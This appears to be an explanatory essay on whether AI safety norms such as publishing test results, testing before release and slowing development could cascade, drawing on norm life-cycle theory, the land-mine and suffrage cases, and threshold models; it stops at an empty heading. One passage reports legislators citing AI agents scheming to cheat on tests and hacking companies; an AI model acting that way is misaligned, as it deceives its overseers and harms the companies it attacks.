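# Can safety norms spread among AI researchers as abolition and human rights norms did?

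## What is a norm cascade, and which AI safety norms could have one?

A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a new standard of conduct once enough people, companies or governments have adopted it that the rest follow without much more persuasion. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how some moral rules went from being the cause of a few campaigners to being widely accepted within a generation. Women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel land mines are the standard examples, partly because researchers can count the states that adopted each one and date when adoption sped up.

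The best-known account comes from two political scientists, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They took the phrase "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose essay *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) offers a reason why sudden change is possible. Many social arrangements rest on norms that people feel little allegiance to, so they are more fragile than they look. Someone who sets out to change a norm, whom Sunstein calls a norm entrepreneur, can exploit that weakness.

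Safety norms are norms about how to research, test, publish or release AI so as to avoid serious harm. People who build AI now argue over whether to test a model before releasing it, which findings to keep quiet, and whether to slow down. To judge whether norms like these could cascade, we need to distinguish between researchers agreeing with a norm in private, endorsing it in public, and making a sacrifice to follow it. These are easy to confuse but have to be counted separately. The land-mine treaty is a textbook case of confusing them.

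### How to recognise a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The identity may be that of a state, a doctor or an AI researcher. They take a template from the political scientist James Fearon: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". An AI safety norm in this form would be "Good AI companies do not release models they have not tested". The word "good" matters because a shared moral judgement separates a norm from a habit or a convenience. Norms are not necessarily good, however. Slaveholders, and many people who held no slaves, thought slavery was proper, and the institution could not have existed without that belief.

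Nobody can observe a norm directly, so researchers look at what people say around it. People blame those who break a norm and praise those who keep it, and those who break it feel a need to explain themselves. In December 1997, for example, the United States sent an observer to the signing of the land-mine treaty but did not sign. Its representative, Karl Inderfurth, said that it could sign if it found alternatives to its mines on the Korean Peninsula and to one of its anti-tank systems, according to the Arms Control Association's contemporary report, *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The United States would have had no need to justify itself if it had recognised no norm against mines.

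The American mines stayed in place, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm separately from behaviour. They want to find out whether norms change what states do, and if they counted a norm as real only where states obeyed it, the answer would be yes by definition.

The test is weaker when nobody discusses the norm, because silence can mean either that people have fully absorbed it or that it does not exist. An AI company that releases a model without mentioning safety tests might belong to a field where everyone runs them routinely, or to one where nobody expects them. Observers cannot tell which until someone is caught skipping the tests and they can see whether others react.

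### Emergence, cascade, internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink's model, the norm life cycle, has three stages, and different people with different motives advance the norm in each.

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders, who were used to treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, that doctors and the wounded should count as neutral. New norms always compete with older ones like this. Entrepreneurs therefore spend much of their effort renaming familiar practices to make them look wrong, and some break the existing rules on purpose. British suffragettes smashed the windows of government buildings and refused to pay their taxes. Since entrepreneurs usually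 lose more than they gain from this work, the two political scientists find it hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They add that many entrepreneurs do pursue their own interests, but understand those interests in a way that others don't yet share. For example, most women in the world did not at first see the vote as something they needed.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation from which to promote their norms. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work inside an organisation with other aims, which shape what they can promote. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not put figures on many of the benefits. Similarly, a researcher who argues for caution from inside a frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable models, has an excellent platform, but the company's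 interest in selling its products can shape what the researcher is able to promote.

If persuasion works, the norm reaches a tipping point, the level of adoption after which others adopt quickly because so many already have. By then, international rules usually include the norm and specify what counts as a violation and who should object to one. Such rules are not essential, as women's suffrage shows. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, a regional body in the Americas, was not created until 1928, and suffrage spread just as fast in regions without one.

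Whether a norm cascades depends on who adopts it as well as how many do. A critical actor is an adopter without whom the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they made mines, while states that neither made nor used them were not. Finnemore and Sikkink think that the French and British decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped to set off the rush of adoptions at the end of that year. South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered for its moral standing, above all to other African states. Support need not be unanimous, since the norm cascaded even though the United States first favoured a ban and then refused the treaty.

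During the cascade, pressure and imitation replace persuasion. States that have adopted the norm praise those that join and criticise those that do not, and sometimes back this with sanctions or rewards. Campaign networks and international organisations do the same. After the Red Cross had its convention, it helped states teach soldiers the new rules, and it collected and published reports of violations.

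In the model, governments give in to this pressure for three reasons. The first is legitimacy. Citizens judge their government partly by how other countries treat it, so a bad reputation abroad may make it harder to keep their consent. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs to the group. The third is esteem, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Leaders can act on any of these reasons without being convinced of the norm's merits, which makes a cascade fast but may also leave late adopters less attached to the norm than early ones.

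The psychology behind conformity and esteem comes from research on individuals, including experiments in which people made plainly false statements to avoid contradicting their group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that these findings are difficult to generalise to states. AI researchers are individuals, so the findings apply more directly to them than to the states in the original theory. Applying them to AI companies is about as difficult as applying them to governments.

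Internalisation is the last stage, where people follow a norm without debating it. Few people today discuss whether women should vote, for example. Habit helps people internalise norms, but professions help much more, because their training teaches values along with technique. Medical schools teach doctors to put life first, and armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. Many norms never get this far, or even reach a tipping point.

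### Counting the adopters

For women's suffrage, emergence took more than eighty years. The campaign is usually dated from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 in New York State, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did in the next twenty years. The rate rose roughly tenfold, from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

The figures come from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, in which the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. They found that as the century went on, national politics and organisations mattered less to the adoption of women's suffrage, and international links mattered more. Before 1930 no country adopted it without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did. Power doesn't explain which countries went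 first, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland were ten to twenty years ahead of Britain and the United States, home to many of the best-known campaigners.

This curve needs to be read with caution for two reasons. First, some of the later adopters were almost certainly new states, because twenty states made up about a third of the world's total in 1930, which puts the total near sixty, yet 68 had adopted suffrage by 1950. A new state that lets women vote is choosing a founding rule, which is easier than overturning an old one. Second, some adoptions may have been self-interested. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele argues that where suffrage came gradually, which is the most common pattern, it depended on politicians who faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. The suffrage movement gave them information and a ready-made organisation. A steep curve could therefore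 reflect a good deal of self-interest, and the curve alone doesn't show how much.

The land-mine ban spread far faster. Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states in support by May 1997, again about a third of the total. That December, 124 states signed the treaty, but only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and becomes bound only when it ratifies, which usually takes a vote in parliament. *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives 122 signatures at the Ottawa ceremony on 3 and 4 December, and the official list of members in the UN's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* shows that Kenya and Zambia signed later that month. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December, probably because they used the number of signatures.

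The slip matters because it treats a public endorsement as a binding commitment, and the two spread at different speeds. Earlier support makes the count even less clear, since more than 40 states already favoured a total ban in May 1996, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history by members of the Red Cross delegation. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, the treaty body's account, covers the conferences and votes that followed. The Arms Control Association's *The Road to 40* lists the early ratifications by date.

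| Date | What states did | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Favoured a total ban | more than 40 |
| October 1996 | Took part in the first Ottawa conference | 50 |
| December 1996 | Voted for a UN resolution urging a treaty | 155 |
| May 1997 | Supported the ban | about 60 |
| June 1997 | Signed a declaration at Brussels | 97 |
| Early December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 122 |
| End of December 1997 | Had ratified the treaty | 3 |
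| Mid-September 1998 | Had ratified the treaty | 40 |
| Mid-January 1999 | Had ratified the treaty | 60 |

Support passed a third of the world's states in December 1996, in the spring of 1997 or in January 1999, depending on which act counts as support. Voting for a UN resolution requires almost nothing of a government, and 155 governments did so with none against. France and Britain, the two critical producers, ratified the treaty in July 1998, a year after they came to support it.

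The best-known number in the theory comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, who suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. They offer this as a tentative hypothesis drawn from cases, and admit that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The two cases they give numbers for were both successes, so they cannot show how many norms reached a third and then stopped. They also propose that when a norm has a treaty, its entry into force can mark the point of critical mass. The Ottawa treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, well short of a third of states. It received the fortieth on 16 September 1998, nine months after the rush of signatures that critical mass should have set off.

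The one-third rule is even harder to apply to AI. Nobody has a full list of AI researchers from which to calculate a third, and there are so few frontier laboratories that a third of them might be two companies, in which case it would matter more which two they were than what fraction they made up. How many colleagues a researcher would need to see act before acting too is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from experiments rather than treaties.

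States can also abandon a norm after adopting it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the land-mine treaty. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) puts the remaining parties at 162 and adds that Ukraine has indicated it is suspending the treaty. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. The five governments followed the formal exit procedure, as one would expect of states that still recognise the norm. But they had debated whether to keep it, so by the model's definition they had not internalised it, and they left when complying became burdensome.

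### Five norms, from cheap to expensive

"AI safety" is too broad to cascade as a single norm. It covers at least five separate norms, which require very different things of the people who follow them.

Reporting the results of safety tests is the easiest safety norm to adopt. A researcher can add them to a paper, a conference can make them a condition of acceptance, a company can publish them alongside a new model, and a state can require them by law. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of this kind for safety researchers. The code includes transparent verification, disclosure of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "mandatory public sharing of research artifacts". The paper argues that outsiders need something they can check because the field is small and close-knit, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a large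 influence on policy.

Testing before release is a harder norm to adopt, since tests take time and may go badly. The main adopters are companies and any academic groups that put trained models online for others to download. The hardest part is being ready to hold a model back, and a company that tests but would release the model whatever the outcome has adopted only the reporting norm. States take part by making laws. In September 2026 the sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies, and called such behaviour a warning shot, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly.

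Withholding dangerous findings, such as a reliable method for defeating a model's safeguards, conflicts with the older norm that scientists publish their results. It also conflicts with the reporting norm, so a code that makes sharing mandatory would need an exception for dangerous findings. An academic who withholds a result loses a paper, which academic careers depend on, but a company may lose nothing, because secrecy protects its lead over rivals. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it is following a safety norm. Conferences could adopt the norm by asking reviewers to flag hazardous work, and states could adopt it by restricting publication, which is less precise.

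A researcher who refuses certain projects can lose a job, and a company can lose a contract. A conference can decline papers on a subject with little loss to itself, and a state can rule out a type of system for its own forces. But someone else may take the refused work. If a laboratory can fill the vacancy within a month, the researcher has lost a job with little effect on the project.

Slowing development is the norm that requires the most sacrifice, and only companies and states can carry it out. An individual researcher can endorse a slowdown or leave. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated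 AI research, but signing did not commit them to slowing down.

The ranking is rough and can change with the adopter, as the case of withholding shows. But it helps avoid the common error of taking the rapid spread of an easy norm as a sign that a demanding one will follow.

### Why researchers could tip and companies not

Even if nearly every AI researcher came to think that a laboratory should slow down when its models become too capable for its safeguards, and said so, the laboratories might carry on as before.

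Part of the reason is that researchers lack authority over decisions such as release dates, and a company can employ a thousand people who favour a norm without adopting it. The social pressures also differ, since researchers care what other researchers think, whereas a company's directors answer to investors and watch their competitors. If good researchers refused to work for a laboratory that broke a norm, it would lose talent, and this is probably the most direct way for a cascade among individuals to reach a company. Researchers would have to give up jobs for the norm as well as endorse it, and enough of them would have to do so that the company could not easily replace them.

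The larger obstacle is that some norms may do little good unless nearly everyone adopts them. A state that stopped laying mines spared people from those mines whatever other states did, which is one reason the ban could do good without the United States. Each safety report is likewise useful by itself. But a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may make the field as a whole little safer. Nearly every frontier laboratory is therefore a critical actor, and a third of them, or even two thirds, might not be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others choose, though all would be better off if all held back.

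In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This was restraint by one company after an accident, not a norm. Under a norm, other laboratories would have expected the pause and would have blamed OpenAI if it had carried on.

By September 2026, AI leaders had at least begun to talk as if slowing down were a norm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and other major developers backed the call, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Executives and researchers increasingly described a race that they could not safely slow on their own, and asked governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs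 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By the test of justification, this is some evidence of a norm, because people who explain why they cannot yet slow down have accepted that they owe an explanation. The United States accepted the same obligation over its mines in Korea, but left the mines in place.

States are also critical actors. China dismissed the pacing proposal as a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). A norm of publishing test results could spread widely without China, but a norm of slowing development probably could not, because American companies would cite Chinese companies as their reason not to slow down.

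Norms can also spread from the top down. After 1930, governments gave women the vote in countries where no domestic movement had demanded it, and a law could likewise require every laboratory in a country to test its models even if many researchers remained indifferent. Outside rules can then strengthen advocates inside a country or laboratory. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners with a minority view at home who used international norms to improve their position in domestic arguments. Similarly, an employee who wants a release delayed will have an easier time arguing for it if a rival laboratory already delays releases for the same reason, or if the law requires it.

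## Which norms tend to spread, and what does the life-cycle model miss?

The life-cycle model describes how successful norms spread. Many proposed norms fail, so to judge a new norm's prospects we need to know how successful norms differ from failed ones. Finnemore and Sikkink collected the leading hypotheses from other scholars' work, some about the adopters and some about the norm itself, and offered them for future research to test.

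### What helps a norm

States that feel insecure about their standing should take up new norms most eagerly, because they have the most to gain from approval. Japan, for example, was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees, which the political scientist Amy Gurowitz attributes to Japan's insecurity about its role as a political leader. Companies may behave in a similar way. A book reviewed in the political scientist Richard Price's *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (2003) found that cross-border campaigns are more likely to succeed against firms whose products would suffer from a bad reputation. Pressure may therefore work best where it is least needed.

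A norm should also spread further if its first adopters are states that others admire. Almost all the early adopters of women's suffrage were Western. But the admired state doesn't have to be the stronger military power. The social theorist Jon Elster points out that Greece and China were both conquered by peoples who then adopted their norms.

Clear and specific norms should spread more easily than vague ones, because people can only blame a violation that they recognise. It must also be clear that the norm is a duty. *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) distinguishes norms from supererogatory standards, which cover conduct that is admirable but that nobody can demand. If people praise a laboratory for delaying a release but don't blame those that go ahead, delay is admirable but not yet a norm.

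New norms also spread more easily when they fit norms people already hold. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after they changed the name and presented the practice as violence against women. Price calls this grafting a new norm onto an old one. A norm against extrajudicial killings emerged quickly because governments had already accepted the human rights standards behind it.

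How well a norm fits a country's culture is easier to see afterwards than in advance. In March 1999 the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel predicted that German culture would make the state resist real change to its citizenship policy for immigrants, but Germany changed the policy that May.

Sikkink and another political scientist, Margaret Keck, argue more specifically that two kinds of norm do especially well across cultures: norms of equal legal opportunity, and norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, above all when a short causal chain links the act to the harm. A short chain lets people see whom to blame. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while temperance, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. It might also explain why norms against smoking suddenly grew stronger once people learned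 that smoke harms bystanders.

### Price's objection: the case of poison gas

Price denies that the nature of a harm decides whether a norm against it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet states singled them out for a ban. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) points out that a 2013 chemical attack in Syria moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

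Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), trace the ban on chemical weapons to a run of lucky events. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban would matter little. Germany then used chlorine in the First World War and defended it as no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. After the war, lobbyists for the chemical industry and for gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and save the army departments that worked on it. Their exaggerations instead revived efforts to ban the weapons.

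At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on the first use of gas, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The treaty containing the ban never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Delegates found each new ban easy to accept because it seemed only to restate an old one.

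This history counts against the idea that the worst harms attract the strongest norms. Bodily harm is still relevant, since the lobbyists' scare worked by describing it, and Price found that the land-mine campaign won support with graphic images of injuries. The history also supports the hypothesis about fit. Price thinks the ban lasted partly because people associated gas with poison, which the laws of war already forbade.

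The gas case matters for AI because the ban came before the weapon. Such a ban may be easier to obtain early, when nobody has much to lose by agreeing. But the 1899 agreement did not keep gas out of the First World War, and its value was as a precedent for the diplomats of the 1920s.

### Professions as carriers of norms

Finnemore and Sikkink also expect professions to shape policy, because graduates take the values they learned in training into the organisations that hire them. When governments set out to clean up the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded them to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, which helped the ecologists' norms prevail over others.

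Academic fields pass on norms too, often without anyone noticing. In its first fifty years, *International Organization*, the journal that published the life-cycle article, ran only one article on gender or women. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that scholars had absorbed a norm about what counted as a proper subject and so didn't think to write about gender or women. They don't claim that editors rejected such work.

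AI research has less control over its members than medicine does, since nobody needs a licence to build a model. But newcomers still learn from the people around them. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) found that the most common attitude among PhD researchers was to accept AI more readily for help with the literature than for writing, data analysis or experimental design. The paper suggests that colleagues and institutions influence these views, and that familiarity may loosen the norms while new knowledge about AI's effects may tighten them. These norms are about using AI rather than building it safely, but newcomers could pick up safety norms from colleagues in the same way.

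Training can also work against a safety norm, for example when a supervisor teaches students to value publishing every result and beating the best score on a benchmark.

### What the hypotheses predict for AI

Each hypothesis implies something that we can check against the behaviour of researchers and companies.

| What helps a norm | Prediction for AI safety norms | What would count against it |
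|---|---|---|
| Insecure adopters | Laboratories with weak or damaged reputations take up new norms most eagerly | Laboratories with secure reputations take them up just as eagerly |
| Prominent early adopters | Others copy the most admired laboratories and conferences | Practices spread equally well from obscure ones |
| Clear wording | "Publish test results before release" changes conduct more than "develop AI responsibly" | Vague norms change conduct just as much |
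| Fit with existing norms | Reporting test results, which fits scientific openness, spreads more easily than withholding dangerous findings | Researchers accept withholding as readily as reporting |
| Bodily harm and a short causal chain | Norms against present, visible injuries spread before norms against future catastrophes | Norms against future catastrophes spread first or equally fast |
| Professional training | Researchers who learned safety norms as students keep to them more than others do | Training makes no difference to conduct |

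Two of these tests need care. A vague norm may attract more signatures than a specific one because it requires so little, so we have to test wording by what people do after they sign. In the test of fit, if withholding spreads slowly, the reason could be the papers researchers lose as much as the conflict with openness, and we will need other evidence to tell which matters more.

Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis is the least favourable to norms against catastrophe. An AI disaster that killed people would be bodily harm to the innocent, but much of the harm that people fear lies in the future, researchers dispute how it would come about, and nobody can name the victims. If the hypothesis is right, such norms should struggle to spread until an accident visibly injures people and has an obvious cause. Until then, we would expect campaigners to try to shorten the causal chain by pointing to smaller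 incidents, as the American state legislators did when they called reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

Price's account of chemical weapons suggests instead that companies and states might accept a norm about a system that doesn't yet exist, because they would give up little by doing so. Campaigners could then build on it later. On this view, even weak early agreements matter, as long as people keep citing them.

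### Failures, disputes and resistance

The evidence for all these hypotheses comes mostly from norms that succeeded. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that scholars' focus on the people who promote new norms has biased their choice of cases. If nine out of ten successful norms were about bodily harm, but nine out of ten failed norms were too, knowing that a norm was about bodily harm would not help us predict whether it would succeed.

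Price concedes part of this. Several of the books he reviewed suggest that weak treaties can grow into strong norms, and he says that nobody can confirm this without also studying the weak treaties that withered. But he doesn't think the complaint is damning, because many of these scholars were answering sceptics who held that moral campaigns are doomed, and a few clear successes refute that. He adds that Keck and Sikkink did examine failures, and that sceptics are free to study more of them. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is less help in estimating how likely a new norm is to spread.

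Comparing many cases at once is a better remedy. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2020), in *Why International Organizations Commit to Liberal Norms*, made the first large statistical comparison of such commitments across international organisations. In a 2018 draft, Tallberg and colleagues found that organisations were more likely to adopt liberal norms when their member states already followed them at home. Links between organisations through shared members, and rules that gave norm entrepreneurs access, also made adoption more likely. The first finding is good evidence that fit matters, because it doesn't depend on picking out success stories.

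Another criticism is that people go on arguing about what a norm means after they have adopted it. Orchard and Wiener (2024), in *Social in Practice, Contested in Principle*, describe how scholars moved away over two decades from treating norms as fixed and universally accepted. Even a norm that international organisations have widely adopted remains open to dispute. For example, a count of adopters would treat two AI companies as equal if both accepted that good companies test before release, even if one tested for three months and the other for a week.

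Practice can also drift while the norm stays the same. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence's *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025) gives the example of UN peacekeeping. Most outside observers see marked changes in when peacekeepers use force and what work they do, but practitioners often describe the work as continuous with the past. Some changes of this sort are unintended, and the life-cycle model explains little about them because it begins with someone who sets out to change a norm.

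People who defend the existing norm also get too little attention in the model. Bloomfield calls them "antipreneurs" and argues that they have large tactical and strategic advantages when the norm is entrenched. They succeed whenever nothing changes, and where a decision needs everyone's consent, one refusal is enough to block it. They can still lose, as whaling states did to the campaign that ended in the 1982 moratorium. Bloomfield tentatively suggests that the whaling states' opponents had more diplomatic and economic power.

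How much of an advantage opponents of an AI safety norm have depends on what the norm would replace. A rule of withholding dangerous findings challenges the old scientific norm of publication, so its opponents start with an advantage. Opponents of reporting safety tests have no comparable scientific norm to defend, though companies have long kept such information secret.

Norms can also weaken after they seem secure. Bloomfield cites the political scientist Ryder McKeown, who uses the term "norm regress" for the decline of the ban on torture under American pressure. But a violation alone doesn't prove that a norm is declining. Price (2013) argued in a blog post that the response to the gas attack in Syria had strengthened the taboo, partly because both sides denied using gas. Similarly, a laboratory that hides a skipped safety test may still recognise the norm it is breaking, whereas one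 that openly defends skipping the test is challenging the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that completing the cycle is "not an inevitable process", and they allowed that a successful norm can become the old standard that a newer one has to overcome. These passages answer the charge that their model expects steady progress. But a model that lets norms stall or lose ground rules out very little, so its predictions have to come from its hypotheses about which norms succeed.

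Evidence that a norm is failing can mislead. In a 2018 chapter for a collection from the Colombian research organisation Dejusticia, Sikkink argues that campaigners who expose abuses effectively can make their own campaigns look ineffective. If AI companies begin to report accidents they used to keep quiet, the number of known accidents will rise even if conduct improves. A norm can also influence those who reject it. The United States, China, Russia and India all opposed the land-mine treaty, but Bloomfield notes that they largely came to follow it, especially by not selling mines.

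### Can norms keep up with AI?

The life-cycle model cannot predict when a norm will reach its tipping point, but Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were spreading faster than before. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its cascade, while the norm against violence against women took less than twenty. Even at roughly the faster pace, a norm that campaigners first proposed when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 might not cascade until around 2040.

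Safety norms may spread too slowly to keep up with AI. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, argues that AI develops much faster than norms usually form, and that this causes problems whether governments make the rules, institutions recommend them or people settle on them without direction. Governments that hurry may regulate the wrong thing. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which stayed in force for 31 years, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead.

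Students and authors use a new tool as soon as it appears, so universities and scientific publishers have to write rules for the technology as it stands. They also watch one another, so a rule may spread because the first or most prestigious institution chose it, whether or not it is the best one. If the prominence hypothesis is right and norms spread more readily from admired institutions, admired laboratories can spread poor safety tests as easily as good ones.

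When no authority imposes a norm, several alternatives may compete for a long time before one suddenly wins. Baronchelli warns that such a shift can come without early signs and need not favour the best norm. Some of the evidence comes from *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018), in which he and three colleagues analysed 2,541 changes in linguistic conventions over two centuries. They found that bottom-up changes started more slowly than changes that an authority imposed. But adopting a new linguistic convention takes a writer almost no effort and threatens nobody's profits, so the findings are a better guide to safety norms that are easy to adopt, such as reporting test results, than to slowing development.

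Other research suggests that norms don't change at a steady rate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that societies often change in discrete jumps. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that some norms stay entrenched even when they do harm, and that law can lead informal norms, as it sometimes did with social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic. A few years of slow progress are therefore weak evidence that a safety norm has failed. Speed can also be a problem, because a norm that names a particular test could reach most laboratories just as new models make that test useless.

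## How many people must change before the rest follow?

Norms can change in jumps because people watch one another before they decide what to do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. The threshold is the point at which joining in starts to do the person more good than harm, so it depends on what they stand to lose. Teachers without tenure, for example, should have a higher threshold for going on strike than teachers with it.

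### One person in a crowd of 100

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

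If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does.

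At each step, the share of people who have joined equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share who had joined by the step before. The process stops when no one else joins, which can happen early in one group and late in another with the same average threshold. If thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation, a measure of spread, increases to roughly 12.2. Just above that figure, nearly everyone riots. A wider spread gives more people the low thresholds needed to start a cascade.

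Chance matters too. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter calculates that 37% of the crowds will have nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one such person but nobody ready to go second. So two AI laboratories that hire from the same pool could develop quite different safety norms, and their cultures or managers might not explain the difference.

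### Hidden preferences and common knowledge

Thresholds are hard to observe, partly because people hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) bases a theory of revolutions on this fact. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. When people who dislike their government decide whether to say so, they weigh the rewards and punishments against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one more voice makes almost no difference. While the opposition looks weak, most of them keep quiet, which makes it look weaker still. A minor event that makes the opposition look a little stronger can then lead a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to do the same.

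This would explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's collapse while telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that citizens who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

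The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because a quiet population full of secret opponents looks the same from outside as a contented one. An anonymous survey is the obvious way to tell them apart, among AI researchers as well as citizens.

When people hide their views, they can create pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. To measure it, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think, as *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, points out. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believe that humans contribute to climate change, by 7.5% in Indonesia and as much as 20.8% in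 Brazil.

Correcting the mistake in private may not be enough. Suppose every researcher at a laboratory reads, alone, that 80% of the staff want longer safety tests. Each now knows that most colleagues agree, but not whether those colleagues know it too, so each may still expect to be the only one to speak. If the director reads the figure out at a meeting of the whole staff, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The staff still don't know what their colleagues will do about it.

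### When does switching pay?

A short calculation shows how costs and penalties move a threshold. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the share of a group that follows the new norm. People who follow it gain *a·p* from fitting in with the others who do, and pay a cost *c*, such as a lost publication or a delayed product. People who keep to the old norm gain *b*(1 − *p*) from fitting in with the rest, and pay a penalty *f*, which could be a fine or their colleagues' contempt. Switching pays when

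*a·p* − *c* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*) − *f*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *b* + *c* − *f*, and therefore

*p* ≥ (*b* + *c* − *f*) / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* and *b* both set to 1, the threshold depends on the cost and the penalty alone.

| New norm | Cost *c* | Penalty *f* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderately costly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Very costly | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1, which is unreachable |
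| Very costly, with a penalty on the old conduct | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the third case, a cascade cannot succeed however many people campaign for it, because each person would do better to switch back even if everyone else had switched. Any penalty above 0.2 makes the norm sustainable once enough people follow it. A penalty of 2.2 would make people switch without waiting for others, roughly as an effective law does.

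The calculation treats everyone as identical. In a real group, *a*, *b*, *c* and *f* differ from person to person, so their thresholds vary, as in Granovetter's crowd. Some people believe in a norm so strongly that they find following it rewarding in itself. Their *c* is negative, and they may act even if nobody else does. The group that *p* measures also depends on who is deciding. For a researcher, *p* may be the share of colleagues who follow the norm. For a company deciding whether to slow down, *p* is the share of rivals that follow it, and *c* is the business the company would lose to the rest.

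### A quarter of the group

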